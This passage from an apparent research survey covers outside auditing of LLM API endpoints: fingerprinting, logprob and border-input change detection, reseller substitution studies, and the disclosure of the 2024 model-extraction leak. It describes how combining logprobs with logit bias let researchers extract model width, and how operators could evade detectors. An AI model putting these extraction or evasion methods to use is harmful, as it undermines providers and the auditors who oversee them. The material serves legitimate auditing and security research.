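| This is not the advertised model | A copy of the advertised model that the auditor trusts |
| This endpoint has changed since last week | The endpoint's own earlier answers |

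To identify the model behind an endpoint, an auditor needs a library that includes that model, because otherwise even the best match will be wrong. To show that the endpoint isn't serving the advertised model, the auditor needs a trusted copy of that model but doesn't have to know what replaced it. Detecting a change takes only a record of the endpoint's past answers, so it works even for closed models, but it won't catch an endpoint that has served the same wrong model from the start.

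The claims also call for tests of different sensitivity. A test that identifies models should ignore small differences, so that it still classifies a slightly updated Llama as Llama, while a test for changes should detect almost any difference. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers can often convert one kind of test into the other.

Attackers and auditors can use the same fingerprinting test. Both send the same queries and compare the answers with the same kind of library, and they differ only in what they do with the result. *LLMmap* can help an attacker choose a suitable attack, but *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to check whether resellers were delivering the models they advertised. An attacker with a list of known weaknesses needs only the model's name, so a fingerprint may be useful in an attack even if it reveals nothing about the model's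 internals. Bruckner gives that limit as the reason he thinks his own fingerprints have little offensive value.

### Tracking logprobs

The method Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 tests only whether the served model has changed. The auditor sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and asks for one token in reply, along with the logprobs of the most likely tokens. The auditor repeats this request several times in each of two periods. Because the logprobs vary slightly between replies, the auditor averages each token's logprob over each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor fills in the lowest logprob on that list, since the true value can't be higher.

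The distance between the two periods is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ_i |*a*_i − *b*_i|

where *n* is the number of tokens, and *a*_i and *b*_i are the average logprobs of token *i* in the first and second period. Here is a small example with two tokens and three replies in each period.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies last week | −0.40, −0.41, −0.42 | −1.46, −1.48, −1.50 |
| Average | −0.41 | −1.48 |
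| Replies this week | −0.50, −0.51, −0.52 | −1.28, −1.30, −1.32 |
| Average | −0.51 | −1.30 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.18, so *S* is 0.14. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor runs a permutation test, which means pooling all six replies, dividing them into two groups of three in every possible way, and calculating *S* for each division. If nothing has changed, the division into last week and this week should look much like the others. There are 20 divisions, and only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.14. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, is therefore 2/20, or 0.1.

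That is weak evidence only because the sample is so small. With ten replies in each period there are 184,756 possible divisions, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. In practice the software tries a random selection of divisions instead of all of them.

To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them a little more, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They compared logprob tracking with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and the test from *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), which compares longer answers. The costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

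| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking may not be more accurate overall than the quiz, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the quiz needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

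### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues replaced the permutation test with a cruder rule for their survey of 189 commercial endpoints. They compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The rule therefore misses subtle changes that the method can detect in the laboratory, and the AUC of 0.915 doesn't describe the rule's accuracy.

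Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, while none of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. All but three of the changes affected open models, whose weights are public and which customers might reasonably expect to stay the same.

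Nobody has confirmed what happened in these cases. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 cases was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

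### Prompts on the border

Most endpoints don't return logprobs, so the same group's *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a test that needs only the text. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, so repeating a prompt usually produces the same answer. But some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, leave two tokens almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the calculation determine which one the model outputs. Even a very small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which it outputs the same token every time.

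The auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping the ones that get more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks whether three new answers to each still show the same variety. It uses five inputs because a single one would too often suggest a change when there was none. If two tokens are still tied, three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), but all five inputs would do this together only about once in a thousand checks.

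In the group's own benchmark, this test reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest other text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, so the method works on many services that hide their logprobs.

They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Two others affected DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The researchers suspect a similar replacement there, because Together had redirected that model to a newer version the same month. The confirmed case shows that the method can detect a real substitution, though customers could also have learned of this one from the changelog.

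### Comparing an endpoint with the published model

Anyone can download an open model's weights and compare its answers with those from an endpoint advertised as serving it. Gao and colleagues did this in 2024, with a particular interest in quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run but can also make it less capable, and customers may not know that a provider has used it.

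Their test collects several answers to each prompt from the endpoint and from the original model. It measures the similarity of two answers by lining them up and counting the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is then

distance = similarity within source 1 + similarity within source 2 − 2 × similarity between sources

If answers from the same source match at 30% of positions and answers from different sources match at 25%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If both sources are the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The auditor can again shuffle the answers to see how large a distance might arise by chance.

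In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, all serving one of four Llama models. Because providers commonly run models at either full or 16-bit precision, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both versions. Eleven endpoints, about a third, failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was one of them, and its endpoints passed. The paper declares Liang's interest in the company. The figures are too old to describe these companies today, but later audits have reused the method.

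Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed an alternative that needs only one answer to each prompt from the endpoint. The auditor sends the same prompt 100 times to its own copy of the model, then uses that copy to score every answer, including the endpoint's, by how unlikely its tokens are. The endpoint's answer is ranked by the fraction of the 100 it outscores, so an answer that scores higher than 73 of them has a rank of 0.73. If the endpoint is serving the same model, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a different model will usually make them bunch together.

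The rank-based test did better than Model Equality Testing in most of the experiments, including all those with hidden system prompts that made a model ignore its safety rules. But neither test could reliably recognise 8-bit quantized versions of the open models Gemma and Mistral, so an endpoint that passes may still be serving a mildly quantized model. The rank-based test also requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used to check closed models.

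When Zhu and colleagues tried both methods on commercial services, both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita as different from the original. Model Equality Testing also flagged Mistral 7B at Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every other character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. An auditor who had relied on the first Model Equality Testing result might have accused Hugging Face of replacing the model.

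### Shadow APIs

Auditors of closed models have to use the developer's own service as the reference. Zhang and colleagues did so in a study of shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them, and don't disclose how they obtain that access. The researchers found 17 such services, used in a total of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular ones in detail, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

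*LLMmap* identified a different model from the one advertised on 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%). Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its reference fingerprint. The researchers also tested the method on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It raised a false alarm in 3% of the tests where the model was as advertised and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce about one false alarm, so 11 mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance.

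The evidence about which models the services used instead is weaker. *LLMmap* reports the closest match in its library, which may not be the model being served. It matched two services' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4 9B, a small open model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test, which would be surprising for such a small model, and their fingerprints were not very close to GLM-4's. They may have been serving a model that wasn't in the library. In two other cases, the closest match was a larger model than the one advertised: GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would have little to gain from such a swap, so these may be misidentifications.

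A service can also pass a fingerprinting test and still perform worse than the official version. All three services appeared to serve the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Fingerprinting isn't designed to detect this kind of change in a model's settings.

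Differences like this can distort safety research. One test measured how readily models give harmful answers when a user disguises the request, with higher scores being worse. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have thought it safer than it was.

The researchers don't extend their results to the other 14 services. They use "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint, without concluding that the seller intended to deceive.

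### One-word answers

Bruckner's July 2026 study covered many more models but used much simpler questions. He gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or animal or flipping a coin, in four languages. Most models did each task 30 times in each language. The whole survey cost $34.

He measured the distance between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they share no answers. To test the method, he split each model's answers in half and compared each half with the other half and with halves from other models. He reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that at one threshold the method rejected 7.3% of the genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of the false ones. When he used only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, which took about 120 queries, the rate rose to 10.6%.

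The two halves came from the same mix of providers, which made the task easier than a real audit. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner could compare 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the distance between the two versions was above the 5th percentile of distances between different models. That is a fairly low threshold, but some pairs far exceeded it. The distance between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail was 0.716, while the median distance between different models was 0.463. He lists possible innocent causes, including updated weights, permitted quantization and caching, and does not accuse anyone of fraud.

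The fingerprints also give evidence of where models come from. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were at a distance of only 0.141 from those of Qwen3 235B, an open model from China. That is almost the same as the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers, which was 0.140. This is strong evidence that the two models are closely related, though it doesn't show how Writer made its model. A lack of resemblance is harder to interpret, because extensive further training can apparently erase the resemblance between related models. One of NVIDIA's models is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, yet its answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

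Bruckner left out models whose reasoning he could not switch off, because reasoning before answering may change the distribution of a model's answers. The survey therefore omits some of the most capable models.

### The relay audit

In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues published a similar test for resellers, which they call relays, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. For each of five prompts, the model chooses from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted service, then 50 to each from the relay, which takes 250 requests to the relay in total. A chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts, gives a p-value for each prompt.

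The auditor then has to combine the five p-values. The researchers use the Cauchy combination test:

*T* = (1/*J*) Σ_j tan[π(½ − *p*_j)]

overall p-value = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

where *J* is the number of prompts and *p*_j is the p-value for prompt *j*. Suppose one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5. The first contributes about 318 to the sum and the others contribute nothing, so *T* is about 64 and the overall p-value is 0.005. A simple average of the five would be 0.4, which would hide the one prompt that exposed the difference.

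The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and substituted each model for every other, which gave 240 combinations. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Auditing one of them cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus up to 96 cents for a reusable set of reference answers.

In simulations, the method could also identify the substitute and estimate how much of the traffic it handled. When the substitute handled half, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points. This assumed that the substitute was one of the 15 other models and handled the same share of requests for every prompt. The researchers arranged all the endpoints in these experiments themselves and did not audit any commercial relays, so the study does not show how common cheating is.

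The test can raise an alarm even when the relay serves the right model, if the settings differ. It was run on 26 such changes, including an added system prompt and a lower temperature. When DeepSeek Flash was told to answer directly or use a particular format, the test flagged it in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, but even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, raised an alarm in up to 31% of audits. A relay that adds a harmless instruction to every request could therefore fail the test almost as often as one that replaces the model.

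### What a positive result does not prove

A positive result means that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference by more than chance would explain. The cause may be a different model, but it may also be different hardware, new software or a change in how the provider batches requests, each of which can alter how the chips round numbers. These effects are usually small, but the tests can detect them. If an auditor collects all its reference answers before a provider moves to new chips, the move may look like a change of model.

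Unintended changes can also be harmful. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites a series of bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fingerprint test might have caught the problem sooner, but an auditor who concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model would have been wrong.

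Chauvin and colleagues' method can't distinguish between causes of a change. They don't consider this a serious weakness, because they think providers should disclose any lasting change that affects the answers, whatever its cause. That may be enough for customers and researchers, but a regulator deciding whether a provider must repeat its safety tests needs to know the cause, and would have to ask the provider or inspect its records.

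Random errors also accumulate when auditors test many endpoints. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, and an auditor uses a test with Bruckner's equal error rate of 7.3%. The test would flag about 46 of the 50, but it would also flag about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. Repeating the test would remove many of these errors, but not a systematic one like the missing space at Hugging Face. To find a systematic error, an auditor has to read the answers, try a second method, or use the same settings to test an endpoint known to serve the right model.

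A dishonest provider can also imitate the expected answers or evade the test, so passing doesn't prove that the provider serves the right model to everyone.

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. This would avoid some of these problems. The customer wouldn't have to infer the model from its behaviour, so harmless rounding differences would no longer cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues recommend attested services for researchers who can use open models, and Bruckner sees attestation as a complement to his own test.

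But attestation requires suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation, and a reseller that hides where it gets its models has little reason to cooperate. The signed statement also has to cover everything that matters. A statement covering only the weights wouldn't reveal reduced reasoning, the suspected problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fingerprinting is less conclusive, but any customer can do it without permission. Chauvin and colleagues propose running inexpensive tests frequently and investigating further when one raises an alarm. A regulator could ask for an attestation at that point.

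## Disclosure and publication: who decides whether a window stays open

An outside auditor can measure only what a company's service returns, and the company can change that at any time. Companies often do so after a security researcher reports a leak. Researchers commonly report leaks through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual waiting period as 90 days.

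The disclosure procedure involves the finder, the company and the public. It works well when all of them want the flaw fixed, as they would if a bug let strangers read customers' messages. But an auditor may want a leak to stay open, and auditors and regulators normally take no part in the procedure.

Closing the leak didn't matter in the prompt-cache audit by Gu and colleagues, because they were testing for the leak itself, and anyone can still run the test after a company closes it. In model extraction, the auditor uses the leak to learn something else, such as the model's width. Closing the leak doesn't change the width, but it makes it harder for outsiders to measure.

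### From the first idea to the fix

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their extraction attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on services such as ChatGPT. Finlayson and colleagues found the same leak while the companies were still working on a fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Carlini's team has the idea |
| November 2023 | The team builds a working demonstration |
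| December 2023 | The team notifies the companies, and a 90-day waiting period begins |
| 1–19 February 2024 | Finlayson's team collects outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo |
| After the 90 days | Google changes its service |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its service |
| Later in March 2024 | Both teams have published |

Carlini's team notified every service it knew to be vulnerable. It also told several popular services that were not, in case a variation of the attack worked on them. The team does not mention notifying any regulator or independent auditor. The researchers also had close ties to the companies. According to the affiliations in their paper, nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

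The waiting period happened to help the other team, Finlayson and colleagues, who finished collecting their data 13 days before OpenAI changed its service. If OpenAI had acted as soon as it heard about the leak, the team would have needed a much more expensive method to estimate the model's width.

Carlini's team published the widths of three older OpenAI models, because OpenAI had retired them and the researchers thought the figures could do no harm. The team withheld the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, as OpenAI had asked, and deleted the data they had collected in the attack. Finlayson's team published its estimate for the same model.

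Anyone who wanted to check OpenAI's model therefore had only an unconfirmed figure. A regulator with the power to demand the true width could have checked the estimate without making the width public.

### Did the fix harm oversight?

The simple argument that fixes like this one make AI companies harder to oversee holds only in part for the 2024 fix. Its premises are that the fix removed an ability outsiders had, that auditors relied on that ability, and that nothing else does the same job.

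Google and OpenAI's fix limited customers' ability to use logprobs together with logit bias, the option that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack cost a tenth as much when a customer could use both. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the possible outputs of a model resembling gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between about $500 and $2,700 with logprobs, depending on how much the service's answers varied, and about $16,000 without them.

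That increase would stop many students and small research groups, but a national regulator could easily afford it. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that one group could pay for the map and publish it for others to reuse. But an auditor would need a new map whenever the company changed the model's final layer, so regular monitoring would still be expensive.

There is much less evidence that auditors relied on the combination. Finlayson's team measured one commercial model and used open models to demonstrate how to identify a model from its outputs, but only proposed the other audits. The fix came about five months after Carlini's team saw, in October 2023, that the attack was practical, so auditors had little time to adopt a method that nobody had yet published. The fix closed off a promising line of work, but there is no sign that it interrupted an existing programme of audits.

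Whether anything can replace the method depends on what the auditor wants to know. Many services still return logprobs on their own. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got correct replies from 710 of the 813 endpoints listed on the OpenRouter gateway. Of those 710, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, including all the available models from xAI and several from OpenAI. Logprobs are enough to track whether a model has changed, which costs a few cents a year. On many of the other endpoints, an auditor can detect changes from the text alone.

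A measurement of a model's width is harder to replace. An outsider who sees only twenty logprobs at a time can't tell where the rank of the outputs stops rising, so they have to pay for the slower method or ask the company for the width. The argument therefore fails as a claim about all oversight, because auditors can still detect changes, and more cheaply than before. It is stronger for an outsider who wants to check a company's statement about the size of its model.

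### An earlier change that cost auditors more

The argument works better for a change that attracted less attention. OpenAI once let customers see logprobs for the tokens in their own prompts as well as in the model's reply. According to Carlini and colleagues, it removed this option in 2023. They cite the change as a precedent for their proposed fix, and it had also ruled out one way to make their attack cheaper.

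With the old option, a customer could submit any passage and see how likely the model found each word. Many membership inference tests start from this measurement. A news publisher that had hidden a random number in an article, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, could have compared that number's probability with those of other numbers. Logprobs for the model's own replies are a poor substitute, because the model chooses the words. Without the old option, people with a legal claim can't easily get the same evidence unless a court orders the company to provide it.

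### Choosing among fixes

A company can usually close a leak in several ways, some of which harm auditors more than others. Carlini and colleagues considered the following fixes, among others, and discussed the drawbacks of several of them for ordinary customers. The effects on auditors follow from how each fix works.

| Fix | Cost to ordinary customers | Effect on outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
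| Remove logit bias | They can no longer steer the choice of words | They lose complete outputs but keep logprobs |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | They can block words but not favour them | They lose complete outputs but keep logprobs |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | They lose only the combination | Complete outputs become more expensive |
| Add random noise to the outputs | The model may become less useful | Small changes to the model become harder to detect |
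| Look for suspicious patterns of queries | The system may flag innocent customers | The company may block auditors, whose queries look like an attacker's |

Google and OpenAI chose to restrict the combination, one of the milder options for auditors. Carlini and colleagues noted that customers had several legitimate uses for logit bias, and thought public demand might make it hard to hide logit information completely. Auditors therefore benefit when paying customers want the same data, but they lack that protection for features few customers use.

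Companies can also close a window without any report of a flaw. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests to its GPT-4.1 models that asked for replies of fewer than 16 tokens, though it did not apply this limit to its own service. Chauvin and colleagues had designed their monitoring around single-token replies. They don't give a reason for the change, which may have had nothing to do with audits.

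Monitoring remained cheap under the new minimum. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, hourly monitoring with 16-token replies would cost at most about $1.70 a year, compared with 14 cents before. But a monitor that kept requesting one token would have stopped working that afternoon, and its owner could not have collected the missing answers later. No waiting period or public notice protects auditors from such changes.

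### Whether to publish

Researchers also decide what overseers can do by choosing how much to reveal about an attack or a test. Carlini and colleagues argue that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that malicious people are likely to find one this simple. The second team's discovery is good evidence that others would find it. Carlini and colleagues also waited to publish until the affected companies had changed their services, so readers couldn't simply repeat the cheapest version of the attack.

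Publication also exposes weaknesses in tests. Kimpson found serious errors in Gargiulo and Kulp's two detectors of GPU training because he could try the published versions on his own recordings. If the detectors had stayed secret, an inspectorate might have discovered these errors only after installing the detectors. An operator accused of breaking a rule will also want to know how the test works before accepting the result.

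A dishonest operator can use a published test to learn what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, which a University of Washington team built to write and detect fake news. When the team used the detector to remove the articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector recovered only after the team trained it on many of these articles. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, since anyone with a copy can keep trying until something gets past it.

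### When publication helps the overseer

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the company time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison might mislead AI researchers. They argued that the effect of publication depends on whether it helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps those who want to prevent it.

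Deciding whether to publish security research involves asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, whether a good defence exists, and how quickly that defence can spread. These questions tend to favour publishing software flaws, because programmers can often fix one within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. The case is weaker for locks. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key.

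The extraction leak resembled a software flaw in that Google and OpenAI could each fix it for all users at once by changing their own service. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework therefore suggests that publication would do the companies little harm. But because the leak was easy to fix, anyone who hoped to use it in an audit could easily lose it.

In a verification test, the operator who wants to cheat is the attacker and the verifier is the defender. If a reseller learns to recognise a published set of prompts, an auditor can write new ones in an afternoon. Inspectors could also update the software that analyses readings from sensors in a data centre, but if an operator found a way to defeat the sensors themselves, inspectors might have to replace thousands of them. Researchers therefore have more reason to withhold details about installed hardware than about prompts.

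Researchers have also publicly released recordings of GPU current. A determined government probably learns very little from them, because it owns the same chips and can measure them itself. The recordings are much more useful to a university group that can't afford an H200. A trained detector gives an operator more than recordings do, because the operator can test disguised work on it before an inspection. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to actors who can apply an idea but couldn't have come up with it. In chip monitoring, that might mean a company with ordinary engineers and no security laboratory.

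No inspectors use these detectors yet, which favours openness. An operator that learns to evade today's version may gain little by the time an agreement exists, and researchers can find and correct the detectors' faults before then. The case for openness will weaken once inspectors choose a particular detector and alarm threshold. They could keep those choices secret and still publish the general method and its error rates.

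Baker and colleagues suggest a similar mixture for verification in general, in which it may be best to publish some mechanisms for review and keep others confidential. If the technical details are public, outsiders can test the mechanisms and both sides can trust them, but a dishonest operator can study them too. Keeping some confidential means the operator also has to worry about measures it doesn't know about. This would be harder to arrange under a treaty, because the inspected state has to be sure that a secret device in its data centre isn't stealing its models.

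Baker and colleagues also left some things out of their own working paper. Its table of unsolved research problems covers security features on chips, network taps and sensors, but lists no problems for whistleblower programmes, staff interviews or intelligence work. They explain that they filtered the list, partly to avoid encouraging technology that is easy to abuse, such as lie detectors, and that their research was unclassified. They describe the weaknesses of these methods in general terms, including the risk that staff will lie successfully. But the gaps in the table don't mean that the methods are ready, and they leave outside researchers with less guidance on how to improve them.

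Shevlane and Dafoe reject some researchers' argument that holding back a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Since everyone could use the same excuse, they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Carlini and colleagues' argument is better than that excuse because it concerns what malicious people would find by themselves. It is less convincing for a specialised test that only a few laboratories could have developed.

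### Access with the company's permission

Auditors would depend less on leaks if companies gave them the information directly. Structured access means letting outsiders use a model through a controlled service that gives them what they need and limits misuse. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to learn what such a service should offer. They found that some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to suitable models.

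Bucknall and Trager recommend a separate research API for people the company trusts whose projects are relevant enough. It would show logits, keep old model versions available, identify which model was answering, and provide information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning. They published this in October 2023, the same month Carlini's team realised its attack was practical. An auditor with this kind of access would not have needed the attack to learn how big gpt-3.5-turbo was.

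But such a service works less well when the auditor doubts the company's honesty. The company knows which accounts belong to auditors and could give them a different model from the one it sells. An auditor could check for this by sending the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. So even with good structured access, auditors still need tests that work without the company's help.

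The company also decides whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. They suggest that universities or non-profits approve applicants instead, and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they admit. They acknowledge that this would achieve little if a company worked with only a few partners or excluded its critics.

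In January 2026, OpenAI still chose its outside testers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes OpenAI's network of vetted testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers interested in safety and misuse could apply to a separate programme. Testers can find flaws that OpenAI wants to fix through these arrangements, but an auditor the company didn't choose has no right to use them.

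### Protection for people who look

A researcher who relies on an ordinary account may break the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Longpre and colleagues also report that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the company alleged in its defence that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

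They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Companies would also offer a technical safe harbour, making reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts and providing a fair appeal against any suspension. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report vulnerabilities promptly and normally keep the details confidential for the agreed period.

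A safe harbour gives researchers little protection if the company alone judges who acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that right. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

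In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs a platform for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that voluntarily adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support a researcher if someone else does. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own programmes. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

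US law still leaves gaps in its protection of security researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also applies only to criminal charges, so a company could still sue. Disclose.io examined ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none included a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. Researchers who test AI models might need a separate protection.

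Even a generous safe harbour wouldn't have stopped the changes of 2023 and 2024. A company can promise never to sue an auditor or close their account and still remove the feature they use. Auditors would need a commitment about the service itself, such as the one Bucknall and Trager propose to show logits and preserve old versions.

### Telling more than the company

Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about when to notify a company and how much to publish. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, which left other companies and researchers unaware of flaws that might affect them too. Carlini's team avoided this by sending advance copies of its paper to every company that might be affected, but it had to decide for itself whom to include.

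Independent evaluators have begun to write common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that the AI evaluator Transluce wrote to meet this requirement distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, which include most problems with how a model acts. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies as a security vulnerability only if it is widely agreed to be undesirable, is likely enough to lead to concrete harm soon, and has a feasible technical fix.

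The extraction leak is hard to classify under Transluce's definition. It had a feasible fix and exposed confidential information, which would normally make it a security vulnerability. But Finlayson's team didn't think it was undesirable, and Carlini's team saw no immediate practical harm in it.

Advance notice can also destroy evidence. If an auditor tells a reseller that it seems to be serving the wrong model, the reseller can switch to the right one before anyone else repeats the test. Customers would then get what they paid for, but a regulator might not be able to establish what happened. An auditor who suspects a breach of the rules should at least save the original answers and have a second party repeat the test before contacting the company.

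Researchers could also send a regulator the same private notice they send the company. The European Commission can now enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which it couldn't do in December 2023. If it learned of a similar leak today, it could ask the company to declare the model's width, use the leak to check the answer, and then let the company close it. Companies might become less willing to let researchers test their models if every report also went to a regulator. The Commission's small evaluation unit would also need someone who could do the measurement within 90 days.

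## Defences against distillation and what outside auditors lose

In 2026, AI companies tightened access to their models again, this time mainly to stop rivals from distilling them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can copy a model's abilities without recovering any of its weights, so the 2024 restrictions on logit bias don't prevent it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading companies routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

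### The accusations and the replies

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI warned US lawmakers in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek.

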